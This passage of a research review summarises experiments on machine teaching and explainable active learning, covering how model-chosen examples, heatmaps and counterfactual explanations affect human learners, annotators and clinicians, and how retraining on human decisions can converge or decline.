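
Human learners break most of these assumptions. An inspector in training may misjudge fading, forget earlier parts or follow a mistaken rule, such as rejecting any part with a smudge. One counterexample may not make them give up that rule for good.

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, therefore modelled a learner who holds one hypothesis at a time. If the next labelled example agrees with it, the learner keeps it. If not, the learner jumps at random to a hypothesis h, with a probability proportional to

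P₀(h) × Π 1/(1 + exp(−α · h(xₛ) · yₛ))

P₀(h) is the hypothesis's initial plausibility, and the product covers only the examples h gets wrong. The sign of h(xₛ) is the label h predicts for example xₛ, its absolute value is the confidence of that prediction, and yₛ is the correct label, +1 or −1. With α = 2, a mistake made with a confidence of 1 cuts a hypothesis's weight to 12% of its previous value, while a near miss with a confidence of 0.1 cuts it only to 45%. This learner can return to a hypothesis that has already failed. As α grows, the weight of any failed hypothesis approaches zero, and the model approaches the perfect learner.

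Finding the smallest sufficient set of examples for such a learner is computationally intractable in general. The STRICT algorithm instead adds one example at a time, choosing the one that most reduces an approximation of the learner's expected error. Without being programmed to do so, it starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones, whereas an algorithm designed for perfect learners starts with the hard ones.

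Singla and colleagues tested these lessons on crowdworkers, who learned to classify drawings of two invented insects (780 people), photographs of butterflies and moths (300) or photographs of woodpeckers (520). The workers then classified new pictures without feedback. In all three tasks, people who had studied STRICT's examples did significantly better than people who had no teaching. They also did better than those who had studied random examples, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.05 for the insects and p = 0.07 for the woodpeckers).

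### Adding heatmaps and counterfactual images

After each answer, STRICT's learners saw only the correct label, so they had to work out for themselves which part of the picture mattered. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, added a heatmap that highlights the evidence for that label. Their algorithm, EXPLAIN, extends STRICT's model of the learner to favour images whose heatmaps are easy to read, as measured by entropy. Entropy is lower when the highlighted region is small and sharply defined than when it is diffuse. EXPLAIN also favours typical images over outliers, a precaution borrowed from active learning.

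The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to four kinds of lesson, with about 40 people for each combination of lesson and task. Everyone studied 20 images and then classified 20 new ones without help. The table gives average accuracy on the new images.

| Task | Random images | Random images with heatmaps | Chosen images (STRICT) | Chosen images with heatmaps (EXPLAIN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
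| Five butterfly species | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Three diagnoses from eye scans | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Three Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

The first two columns isolate the effect of the heatmaps, since both groups saw random images with correct labels. Heatmaps raised accuracy by almost 12 percentage points on the eye scans and the Chinese characters. This is fairly strong evidence that explanations can improve people's own skill, at least for a few minutes. The two-point gain on butterflies may well be due to chance.

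However, these heatmaps explained the correct label, which the researchers already had. In explainable active learning, the heatmap explains the model's prediction, which may be wrong.

On the Chinese characters, EXPLAIN did slightly worse than random images without heatmaps. Its fourth image showed the same character as the third but looked very different, and most learners got it wrong. Mac Aodha and colleagues suspected that the algorithm modeled learners poorly because it used a neural network's features to determine which images look alike. They asked 51 crowdworkers to group the characters by appearance, rebuilt the model from those groupings and scored the heatmaps by hand. Accuracy with EXPLAIN then rose to 65.4%. Both changes, made at the same time, brought the algorithm closer to how people see the images.

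A heatmap shows where the evidence for one label lies, but not what would have to change for another label to be correct. The method in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows this using two photographs that a network classifies as different bird species. It tries replacing each cell of the network's internal grid for the first image with each cell from the second, and keeps the replacement that most increases the probability of the second species. It repeats this until the network's classification changes, which took 5.3 replacements on average for similar species. The learner sees both photographs with the important regions outlined, such as the two beaks.

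In a teaching experiment, 26 graduate students in machine learning took short sessions, each with two bird species, nine training pictures and five test pictures. Students who chose the wrong species in training saw a counterfactual explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap or only a message that they were wrong. Average test accuracy was 78.8% with counterfactual explanations, 74.3% with heatmaps and 71.1% with no explanation. This ranking is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. The advantage of counterfactual explanations over no explanation reached a confidence level of only 87%, below the usual 95%, and their advantage over heatmaps reached only 51%. In a smaller study of nine people without a background in machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with counterfactual explanations and 61.7% without.

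The two outlined regions showed the same body part in only 20% of cases, so a learner might see one bird's head compared with another bird's legs, which is hard to learn from. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) describes a method that matches corresponding parts and a larger teaching experiment with 155 pairs of species. Its results suggest that matching the parts helps people learn. Another follow-up, *SCOUT* (2020), hid everything outside the highlighted regions during training so that learners couldn't pick up other differences between the birds. Researchers have since moved to medical images. In *Transferring Domain Knowledge with (X)AI-Based Learning Systems* (Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues, 2024), 249 novices learned to classify mammograms.

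### When the best example for the model confuses the person

The threshold example shows why one set of examples may not serve both purposes. Suppose an experienced inspector knows that the threshold is 0.6 but judges fading with a standard error of measurement of 0.05. The active learner's last three queries are at about 0.594, 0.609 and 0.602. These would be the most informative queries if the answers were reliable, but the inspector would answer each correctly only 51% to 57% of the time. A wrong answer makes the search discard the half of the interval that contains the threshold, and the search never returns to that half. In experiments with real annotators, accuracy can also fall on late queries.

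If a novice with the same eyesight studies the ideal pair of examples, at 0.596 and 0.604, the good part will look more faded than the defective one about 45% of the time, and the lesson will seem to contradict itself. With examples at 0.5 and 0.7, this happens less than 1% of the time. A novice who places the threshold halfway between the two examples will be equally accurate with either pair, with a typical error of 0.035. The wider pair is therefore better for this novice. But it leaves more room for error if the novice doesn't choose the midpoint, which is a reason to show closer examples later.

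Limited memory has a similar effect. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, used a psychological model in which people classify a new item by comparing it with examples they remember. For a threshold of 0.5, the probability of placing item x in the upper category is

p(upper | x) = S₊^γ / (S₊^γ + S₋^γ), where S = b + Σ exp(−c · |x − xᵢ|)

S₊ and S₋ are the item's total similarity to the remembered examples xᵢ in the upper and lower categories, respectively. The constant b represents irrelevant memories, and c sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Someone with a low γ retrieves only a few examples before deciding. The researchers estimated all three constants from earlier experiments with people (b = 5.07, c = 2.96 and γ = 4.80).

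If this learner has studied ten examples at 0.45 and ten at 0.55, the model predicts only a 68% chance of classifying an item at 0.7 correctly, because the item resembles both groups almost equally. With examples at 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the chance is 93%. Patil and colleagues searched for the best set of 20 examples for this learner and found two tight clusters far from the threshold. The learner's predicted error was 24.5% with these examples and 39.7% with clusters close to the threshold. For a more computer-like learner, with ten times the value of γ, both sets gave the lowest possible error, 21.6%.

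They then taught 600 crowdworkers to classify lines by length, giving each one of four sets of examples. Zhu (2015) reports in *Machine Teaching* that test accuracy was 72.5% after the optimal set and 69.8% after random examples, a statistically significant difference. Some of this small gain may have come from cleaner labels, because the optimal set always used the more likely label, while the random examples, like the test, included some unlikely ones.

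*Empowering Active Learning to Jointly Optimize System and User Demands* (Lee, Meyer and Gurevych, 2020) presents a way to choose exercises that both help train a model and suit the learner. The software gives language learners texts with parts of words missing and uses their answers to train a model that predicts how difficult each gap is. Each exercise x has an uncertainty U(x), as in uncertainty sampling, and a suitability A(x, v) for user v. One rule picks the exercise with the highest product, U × A. Another picks the one with the highest weighted sum, (1 − λ)A + λU, where a higher λ gives more weight to training the model.

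Suppose one exercise has U = 0.9 and A = 0.2, and another has U = 0.6 and A = 0.8. Uncertainty sampling would pick the first, but the product rule would pick the second because its product is higher (0.48 against 0.18). In simulations based on 3,408 sets of answers from real students, the joint rules served both aims better than the alternatives when the alternatives led to many unsuitable exercises. The simulations couldn't show whether anyone's language skills improved. The model being trained also produces the suitability scores, and it predicted the correct one of four difficulty levels only 37% of the time with the full set of features. It is least able to recognise unsuitable exercises early in training, when avoiding them matters most.

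### Retraining a model on decisions it has influenced

Machine teaching assumes someone has supplied the correct rule. In many workplaces the model learns from people's decisions instead, and those decisions already reflect advice from an earlier version of the model. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, ask where this process leads. In their main example, establishing the true diagnosis for every patient would cost too much, so a healthcare company trains a model on doctors' diagnoses, some of which are wrong.

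Their central concept is the collaborative characteristic function. It takes the quality u of a model's advice and gives the average quality of the decisions that people make with that advice:

Δ(u) = u + δ(u)

The term δ(u) is positive where people improve on the advice and negative where they make it worse. Sühr and colleagues assume that each new model reproduces the latest human decisions perfectly, so its quality equals Δ(u).

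Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and people advised by a model of quality u make decisions of quality Δ(u) = 0.45 + 0.5u. With a first model of quality 0.70, their decisions have a quality of 0.80. The company trains the next model on those decisions, and repeating this process raises decision quality to 0.85, then 0.875, and so on towards 0.90. This is a stable point, where people's decisions are as good as the advice and retraining changes nothing. A perfect first model would decline to the same level, with decisions of 0.95, then 0.925. If people's decisions were always 20% worse than the advice, so that Δ(u) = 0.8u, quality would keep falling, from 0.70 to 0.56 and then to about 0.45.

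Sühr and colleagues prove that if people never make the advice worse, quality never falls from one version to the next and eventually settles. Quality also settles if people never improve on the advice, but in that case it never rises, so convergence does not show that quality has improved. If the function has several stable points, the first model's quality can determine which one the company reaches. If anchoring led people to accept every suggestion, δ would be zero everywhere and the first model's mistakes would be permanent.

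The company can't easily tell these cases apart, because it scores each model by its agreement with human decisions. At a stable point that agreement is excellent, whatever the true quality. To detect a decline, the company must check at least some decisions against outside evidence, for example by following up patients to confirm their diagnoses.

To estimate the function for a real task, the study used the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses from 18 items to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can calculate the best answer, so the quality of every decision is known exactly. The analysis included 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed the study. Each solved ten problems, either unaided or with suggestions from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72% and 92% of the maximum value.

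People who worked unaided under the same payment scheme achieved 90.9%. People given the weakest model's suggestions achieved 89.4%, far better than the model alone, and those given the strongest model's suggestions achieved 92.6%. With stronger models, people's improvement on the suggestions shrank from about 17.5 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 0.5, which puts a stable point at around 92%. On this task, a company could start with a poor model and still end up slightly above unaided human performance.

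The stable point could have been higher, because people sometimes submitted a solution worth less than the model's suggestion, even though the screen showed both values. In groups without suggestions, bonuses for better solutions of up to 20 pence per percentage point had no detectable effect.

The experiment measured six points on the curve but not the loop, because the researchers trained all six models on optimal solutions and never retrained one on participants' answers. When they counted only perfect solutions as successes, they found no stable point in the range they tested. The knapsack problem is also unusual because people can compare two answers by their total values, which a doctor can't do with two diagnoses.

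### An adviser whose user learns

In this model of retraining, the machine changes each round, but people always respond to a given quality of advice in the same way. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the algorithm stays the same and the person learns. The algorithm chooses which medical tests a doctor should order, and the doctor interprets the results. Each test i has a true weight aᵢ in predicting the disease, but the doctor gives it weight hᵢ, which moves towards aᵢ as the doctor uses the test on more patients.

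If test results are independent and on a common scale, the doctor's average squared error is

Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests used + Σ aᵢ² over the tests left out

In the researchers' example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, greatly overrating the first. Using all three tests gives an error of 0.2525, and leaving out the first reduces it to 0.0925. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore leave out the first test, even though it is the most informative.

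The answer changes if the doctor will see more patients. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero from then on. Without the first test, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns to interpret the missing test. By the third patient, the total error is 0.2525 with teaching and 0.2725 without it. If the algorithm counts each patient's error at a fixed fraction of the previous patient's, teaching is worthwhile when that fraction is above 0.64.

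Noti and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the algorithm can do no better than choose one set of tests and keep to it. Delaying a test that is worth teaching only postpones the benefit. The more future patients count in the algorithm's objective, or the faster the doctor learns, the more informative the best set becomes. This gives a precise reason why a tool that maximises immediate accuracy can prevent its users from learning. But most of the analysis assumes that the algorithm has the correct weights and accurate information about the doctor's beliefs and speed of learning.

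The conclusion that the set should never change also depends on the tests being independent. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, Guan, Raman and Fang (2026) consider doctors who use one test result to estimate another they haven't seen. For example, a doctor who never sees oxygen readings may infer them from a chest X-ray and then give them the wrong weight. Guan and colleagues prove that in this situation any fixed set of tests can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best plan. In general, the best plan starts by varying the tests, so that the doctor learns what each one means, and later settles on one set.

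For two equally useful tests, of which the doctor can order only one per patient, they derive the correlation above which alternating is better:

ρ* = √[(1 − δ) / (1 − δ/α²)]

Here δ is the value of each patient's result relative to the previous one's, and each use of a test divides the error in the doctor's weight by α. With δ = 0.99 and α = 2, the threshold is about 0.12, so even a weak correlation justifies variety.

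Guan and colleagues tested their results on simulated doctors. In an earlier experiment with people, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) compared constant advice with advice from an algorithm that gives it only when it is likely to help. Selective advice led to significantly better decisions and also had advantages for learning. But the algorithm chose when to give advice, not which information to show, so the experiment didn't test whether accepting more errors at first makes people more accurate later.

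## Experiments with people who label and correct a model

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied how people, rather than simulated annotators, respond to a model's queries and explanations in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*. They asked crowdworkers to train a model that learned from each answer before choosing its next query.

### Training a model to predict incomes

The crowdworkers judged whether people in a census survey earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and occupation. The survey recorded the true answers, so the researchers could check the crowdworkers as well as the model. The crowdworkers first practised on 20 people and saw the correct answer after each one. Throughout the study, they could look up how common high earners were in each occupation, age group and so on.

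Participants were randomly assigned to three groups, which saw different information with each query. The first group saw only the person's details and supplied a label, as in ordinary active learning. The second also saw the model's prediction and said whether it was correct. The third saw the prediction and an explanation, a bar chart of the five features that most influenced it. An extra bar, labelled "base chance", showed the model's starting point before any features were taken into account. This favoured a low income, because most people in the survey earned less than $80,000. The results cover 36 participants, 12 in each group.

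Each participant answered 20 queries from an early model and 20 from a late one, in random order. The early model had learned from only two labelled examples and was right 50% to 55% of the time. The late model had learned from 200 more queries, which a program answered correctly. Both models chose their queries by uncertainty sampling.

| Measure | Labels only | Prediction shown | Prediction and explanation |
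|---|---|---|---|
| Early model's gain in accuracy (points) | 13.7 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Late model's gain in accuracy (points) | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Annotators' accuracy on early queries | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Annotators' accuracy on late queries | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Agreement with the early model | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Agreement with the late model | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |

The labels-only group improved the early model the most, but the differences between the groups were not significant. With 12 people per group, a moderate benefit or harm could easily have gone unnoticed. The late model barely changed in any group. Ghai and colleagues expected this, because they had picked a stage at which even correct labels barely helped in a simulation.

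### Why annotators' accuracy falls as the model improves

In the labels-only group, annotators were right on 66.7% of the early queries but only 54.2% of the late ones. The other groups' accuracy was also lower on the late queries, and an analysis of all three groups confirmed that these queries were harder (p < 0.001). Tiredness doesn't explain the difference, because the order of the two tasks was random and balanced.

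The likely reason is uncertainty sampling. A model trained on two examples makes uncertain predictions about almost everyone, including people whose income is easy to guess, such as a part-time cleaner. After 200 labels it can classify the cleaner, and its predictions remain uncertain for people whose details give conflicting evidence about their income, such as a graduate in a modestly paid job. An annotator who weighs the details as the model does can do little better than chance on these people. Doing better requires knowledge the model has not yet learned, and few of these annotators seem to have had much of it. Even one of the researchers, who knew the data well, scored only 75%.

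At an accuracy of 54.2%, about nine of every 20 labels are wrong, and an algorithm that treats every label as correct will train on all of these errors. The fall in accuracy also makes answers to queries a poor measure of what people learn, because an annotator whose judgement was improving could still get more answers wrong each day as the queries got harder.

### How an explanation can make a wrong prediction more convincing

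Ghai and colleagues used each participant's practice score to measure task knowledge. Compared with seeing predictions alone, seeing explanations too was associated with better labels from people who knew the task and worse labels from people who didn't (p = 0.03 for the difference between the two effects). The researchers had expected the opposite, that explanations would be most useful to people who knew little about incomes. Participants with low practice scores were also more likely to agree with wrong predictions when they saw explanations (p = 0.05). People who saw no explanations still saw the predictions, so the extra anchoring must come from the explanations.

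This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that an explanation helps with a task only if the person already knows something about it. Someone who knows about incomes can see that the model is giving too much weight to marriage and reject its prediction, but someone who doesn't may see the same chart as five good reasons to accept it.

The evidence is limited, though, because splitting 12 people by knowledge leaves about six in each group, and a score from 20 practice questions has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. An unexpected result from so few people should be repeated before anyone designs a system around it.

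A much larger experiment tested what makes people accept wrong suggestions when there is no explanation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that they were told an AI had extracted from company reports. In fact, the researchers had written the suggestions and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. This gap may partly reflect the particular tables, since the study used only ten. Still, it again suggests that people without task knowledge are poor at catching a model's mistakes.

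Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other participants, whether the suggestions were wrong or correct, so they let more errors through but were no less accurate overall. The drop in rejections is still a concern for explanatory interactive learning, which depends on people correcting explanations even when approving them is quicker. People who had expressed favourable views of AI in an earlier survey also overlooked more errors, but a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference.

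Everyone in that experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes people would have made without them. Agreement between annotators can't show this either, because people who saw the same wrong suggestion may agree on the wrong answer. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of AI suggestions in video labelling with 18 volunteers, compared each annotation with a consensus that included it. The paper warns that similar agreement with the consensus doesn't rule out anchoring.

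Ghai and colleagues suggest asking for the annotator's own answer before showing the explanation, or showing only part of the explanation so that it doesn't reveal the prediction. Another possibility is to explain what the model has yet to learn, which avoids justifying a wrong answer. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people teach a robot arm to carry a mug by demonstrating the movement. The explanation shows them which requirement, such as keeping away from a laptop, needs more demonstrations.

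### Trust in the early and late models

Explanations did help people distinguish a poor model from a better one. On a five-point scale, the explanation group's average trust was 2.42 for the early model and 2.99 for the late one. The labels-only group gave the early model 3.14, although they had seen none of its predictions. The change in trust from the early model to the late one differed significantly between these two groups (p = 0.03). Trust that follows a model's quality is called calibrated, and it could help an annotator decide when to stop labelling.

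The late model was better, but not as good as its accuracy of about 80% suggests. Most people in the survey had low incomes, so a model could reach high accuracy by predicting a low income for nearly everyone. The late model's F1 score was only about 0.59.

People whose overall trust in a model is sensible can still misjudge single cases. An annotator can doubt that the early model is ready for use and still accept its wrong prediction about the next person because the chart looks plausible. Explanations also made the task feel more mentally demanding to participants with some experience of AI, and less satisfying to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

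### The corrections people wanted to make

Ghai and colleagues also invited comments on the explanations, to find out how people would correct a model if the software didn't restrict them. The explanation group left 258 comments on 480 queries. About 45% were little more than "agree" or "disagree", which left 142 with usable content.

| Kind of comment | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust a feature's weight | 81 | Being married counts for too much |
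| Remove or add a feature, or reverse its effect | 28 | Being female should not count against someone |
| Rank features | 12 | Occupation should count for more than marital status |
| Combine features | 10 | Working hours matter less in farming |
| Question how the weights add up | 6 | Every feature points to a high income, but the prediction is low |
| Notice changes over time | 5 | The weight for the same job keeps jumping about |

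CAIPI, the algorithm that turns corrections into new training examples, and the "right for the right reasons" penalty can use only feedback that a feature is irrelevant. Comments about removing a feature are only part of the table's second row, so at least 80% of the comments were in a form these methods could not use. Treating those comments as marks of irrelevance would distort them, because a person who thinks the model gives marriage too much weight may still think it should have some. The comments were also incomplete. Those about weights typically mentioned just one feature, and people tended to say "somewhat less" rather than give a number.

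Explanations broadened what people commented on. The group that saw only predictions wrote mostly about occupation, while people who saw the chart often noticed weights they would not otherwise have thought about.

Participants also rated each explanation, and gave higher ratings when the prediction was correct. Among the predictions they rejected, they tended to rate the explanation higher if the model had been right, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.10). There was no such pattern among predictions they accepted. A high rating for the explanation of a rejected prediction could therefore be a sign that the annotator's label is wrong. CAIPI, by contrast, collects corrections to explanations only when the annotator accepts the prediction.

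*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* tested how accurately people correct explanations. In two experiments, 713 people saw blurred photographs with a box around the area where a classifier had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, their final boxes covered 88% of the correct area on easy images and 62% on hard ones. When the original box was exactly right on a hard image, their final boxes covered only 67% of the correct area, so some of their corrections would have made a correct explanation worse.

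The order of good and bad explanations made little difference. On hard images where the classifier misplaced its box, participants' boxes overlapped the classifier's by 19% when most of its errors came early in the session and by 24% when most came late. Beck and colleagues likewise found that three wrong suggestions at the start did not affect later answers. These results give little support to Teso and Kersting's advice to hide the first few explanations. However, the classifier in the face experiments was fictitious and never learned from the corrections. Finding a face also requires no professional knowledge.

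### Correcting an email program

Software can accept the kind of correction that Ghai's participants most often wanted to make. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an email program the researchers built to sort messages into two topics, hockey and baseball. The program shows users which words it relies on and lets them add or remove words, or drag a bar to change a word's importance. The researchers call this exchange explanatory debugging.

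For each topic, the classifier estimates the probability of word n as

P(word n | topic) = (pₙ + Fₙ) / (Σp + ΣF)

Fₙ is the number of times the word occurs in messages already labelled with that topic, and pₙ is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. The sums cover all the words the classifier uses. Suppose it uses ten words, which occur 90 times in total in the hockey messages, and "stanley", from the Stanley Cup, accounts for four of those. The probability of "stanley" is (1 + 4)/(10 + 90), or 5%. A user who drags its bar up until pₙ is 11 raises the probability to 15/110, or about 14%. As more labelled messages arrive, the program adjusts pₙ so that the correction keeps its influence.

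In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible, starting from ten labelled messages. Forty of them had the explanations and could correct them, while the other 37 could only label messages. The first group spent much of their effort on words and labelled an average of 47 messages, compared with 182 in the second group. The first group's classifiers ended with a higher average F1 score (0.85 against 0.77).

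Both groups had the same 30 minutes, so the comparison accounts for the time spent on corrections. But the result depended on the classifier, which used only ten words unless someone added more. When the researchers retrained it using every word in the labelled messages, the labels-only group's version scored 0.94 and the other group's 0.87. The retraining left out the corrections to words, so it doesn't show how well both kinds of feedback could work together. Still, it shows that where labelling is quick, many plain labels can be more useful than fewer labels with explanations.

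Afterwards, the participants took a test of how well they understood the classifier. They saw three training messages about swimming and tennis, predicted how the classifier would sort 12 others, and gave reasons. The researchers scored only the reasons. People who had used the explanations averaged 15.8 points out of 24, and the others averaged 10.4. About three-quarters of the difference came from words the classifier used that had no obvious connection with the topic.

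The difference in scores is weaker evidence of learning than it appears, because the explanation group could see a chart of the classifier's important words during the test and the other group could not. Some of the difference may come from reading the chart rather than remembering how the classifier works. The test also did not measure whether participants got better at sorting messages about hockey and baseball, which most of them could presumably do already.

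### Doctors and nurses who correct a model

Two experiments from 2025 recruited professionals. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. Their model identifies clinical signs, such as "plaque" or "scale", then uses them to decide whether the patch of skin is malignant. The doctors could move a slider for any sign and see whether the model's diagnosis changed. Seven of them made 93 adjustments in total, but only 14 changed the diagnosis, evidently because the model weighted the signs differently than the doctors would have.

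The model was right about 70% of the study's images. Doctors agreed with its initial diagnosis in 65.6% of cases when they used the sliders and 81.8% when they didn't. Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders brought doctors' trust closer to the model's true accuracy. Another explanation is that doctors used the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis. Doctors' accuracy was almost identical, at 78.6% for those who made adjustments and 78.0% for those who made none.

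In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack while a model suggested moves. Using the sliders was associated with more agreement with the model (86.7% versus 77.1%), but again not with significantly higher accuracy. In both studies, each adjustment affected only the case on the screen, and the model never learned from it.

The participants in the other experiment did retrain their model. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees to improve a model that predicts diabetes. All saw explanations of the model and its training data. Half could edit the data by hand, for instance by removing a variable or excluding extreme values, while the rest could only choose among automatic corrections. After ten minutes, 84% of those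 who edited by hand had made the model more accurate, compared with 67% of the others.

This is good evidence that professionals can improve a model without knowing how to program one, although a higher score may not mean better predictions for new patients. Participants could retrain the model repeatedly to get a better score, and Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that direct control over the data may lead to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely. Understanding of the system rose significantly in the group that edited by hand (p = 0.019), but the change did not differ significantly from the other group's (p = 0.68). Since everyone had explanations, the comparison can't show what the explanations contributed. It also can't show whether the nurses or doctors became better at recognising diabetes.

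The same researchers worked with 35 healthcare experts to evaluate another tool, this one for correcting unrepresentative training data. In *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), they describe the evaluation as a test of their design guidelines, so it again concerns the tool rather than its users' clinical skill.

### What an unaided test would require

Ghai and colleagues did not test their annotators afterwards without the model's help, so their study can't show whether anyone became better at judging incomes. Furby's blackjack players played their first game without the model, but they had no unaided game at the end to compare it with.

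Adding a test to the income study would be fairly simple. Participants would judge new people, chosen at random from the census survey, without the model's help or the reference document. A similar test before the training would provide a starting score.

It would be hard to make a group that sees explanations comparable with one that doesn't. Each label changes the model, so two annotators who disagree once may receive different queries from then on. One solution is to pair participants. One person receives queries and predictions with explanations, and a partner later sees the same recorded sequence without them. The partner's labels would not train the model, but any difference between the two in the final test could be attributed to the explanations.

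The early and late models would also have to be tested with separate participants. The early model is barely better than chance, so someone who learned from its explanations would probably learn something false. The late model has learned real patterns from 200 correct labels, so people might learn something true from it. In Ghai's study every participant worked with both, so a single test at the end could not separate their effects.

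The groups would have to be much larger. If scores on a 40-question test had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, a study would need about 76 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point benefit. With 12 per group, it would have the same chance only if the benefit were about 13 points.

Testing whether the benefit lasts would take even more people, because many would not come back. When Beck and colleagues invited their survey participants to a second task a week later, 39% completed it. At that rate, a study would need to start with about 195 people per group to have 76 per group at the follow-up. That is about 16 times as many as Ghai and colleagues had.

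## Experiments on whether novices learn from a model's explanations

A few experiments include the unaided test that the income study lacked. The participants are beginners, and they don't train the model, which has already learned from labelled examples. The researchers test whether its explanations can help beginners learn the same task.

### Learning to read mammograms from heatmaps

Spitzer and colleagues tried to pass specialists' knowledge to novices through a model. They used a public collection of 5,000 mammography examinations, each with two independent readings. A neural network learned from the specialists' labels to tell images with cancer from images without it. Grad-CAM then produced a heatmap for each image, and the software displayed only the strongest areas so that the colours didn't hide anything important.

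The 249 participants were members of the public in the United States and Britain. They first classified six images so that the researchers could measure what they already knew. In each of the ten rounds that followed, they studied one image with cancer and one without, both correctly labeled, and then classified four other images without help or feedback. The study images had heatmaps for 127 participants but not for the other 122. The researchers didn't tell the heatmap group that the highlighting came from an AI, because knowing this might have changed how people treated it. The session took about 14 minutes.

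In the last round, people who had studied heatmaps classified 84.65% of the images correctly, and the others 82.37%. Each person classified four images in that round, so the gap is about one extra correct answer for every eleven people. Over all ten rounds, the advantage had a p-value of 0.077, meaning that if heatmaps made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one experiment out of 13. Spitzer and colleagues call this significant, but it is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

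The evidence for the heatmaps is even weaker when we look at how much people improved. The paper's regression estimates the rise in accuracy from the first six images to the last round, separately for people with different thinking styles. Averaged over everyone, accuracy rose about 16.2 percentage points with heatmaps and 15.7 without. The heatmap group therefore seems to have both started and finished about two points ahead. Six images per person give only a rough starting level, so this doesn't prove that the heatmaps were useless, but a small head start could account for most of the final gap.

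A questionnaire divided participants into those who prefer to think in pictures and those who don't. Among those who don't, accuracy rose by 19.2 points with heatmaps and 11.9 without. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that heatmaps helped these people find patterns they would otherwise have missed. The same regression implies the reverse for people who prefer to think in pictures, whose accuracy rose by 13.8 points with heatmaps and 19.2 without. If these results hold, giving everyone heatmaps would help some people and hold others back. But this contrast is also significant only at a looser threshold of 0.10, so it may not replicate.

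Accuracy rose mainly in the first three rounds, and it rose faster with heatmaps. Heatmaps may help beginners improve faster at first without changing their final accuracy.

### What the mammogram result leaves unproved

The researchers deliberately used only study images that the model had classified correctly and whose heatmaps matched the specialists' markings, because they wanted to find out what good explanations could achieve. But this meant the heatmaps were nearly the same as the existing markings, and showing beginners those markings would have been simpler and might have taught them just as much. A third group that saw the specialists' markings would have shown whether the model added anything. A model's real advantage is that it can produce heatmaps for images nobody has marked, but those images have no specialist markings to check the heatmaps against.

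The test was also easier than clinical work. With a medical expert's help, the researchers selected images with visible patterns and left out borderline cases. Participants classified about two-thirds of the images correctly before any training. Half of the images showed cancer, a far higher share than in a screening clinic. Participants viewed the images on ordinary screens that don't meet the standards for medical reading.

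The correct labels came from specialists too, not from biopsies. A beginner who scored 85% had learned to agree with specialists 85% of the time, and would have picked up any mistakes that the specialists shared. Finally, each test came straight after the study images, so the experiment didn't measure how much anyone remembered the next day.

In a related exploratory study, *(X)AI as a Teacher*, Spitzer, Goutier and colleagues (2024) found that novices improved as they worked through examples with explanations. Improvement alone is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because people in the mammogram experiment who saw only labelled examples also improved.

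### Feedback on street pictures

Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, reversed the order by having participants answer before they saw the model's answer, so they had to think before getting help. Participants had to decide whether a Google Street View picture showed Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. All 573 online workers saw which city the model had chosen. For a random 281 of them, LIME also highlighted the regions of the picture that most influenced its choice, such as the red brick typical of Hamburg.

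The model was right about 88% of held-back pictures. The researchers never told participants the true city, to imitate workplaces where nobody can look up the answer. If the model did equally well on the pictures in the experiment, about one in eight pieces of feedback was wrong. In those cases, people in the explanation group also saw highlighted evidence for the wrong city.

Participants got an average of 5.3 of the ten pictures right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Those who saw explanations averaged about a quarter of a picture more. The correlation between seeing explanations and the score was 0.07, and a simple test of that correlation gives a p-value of about 0.10.

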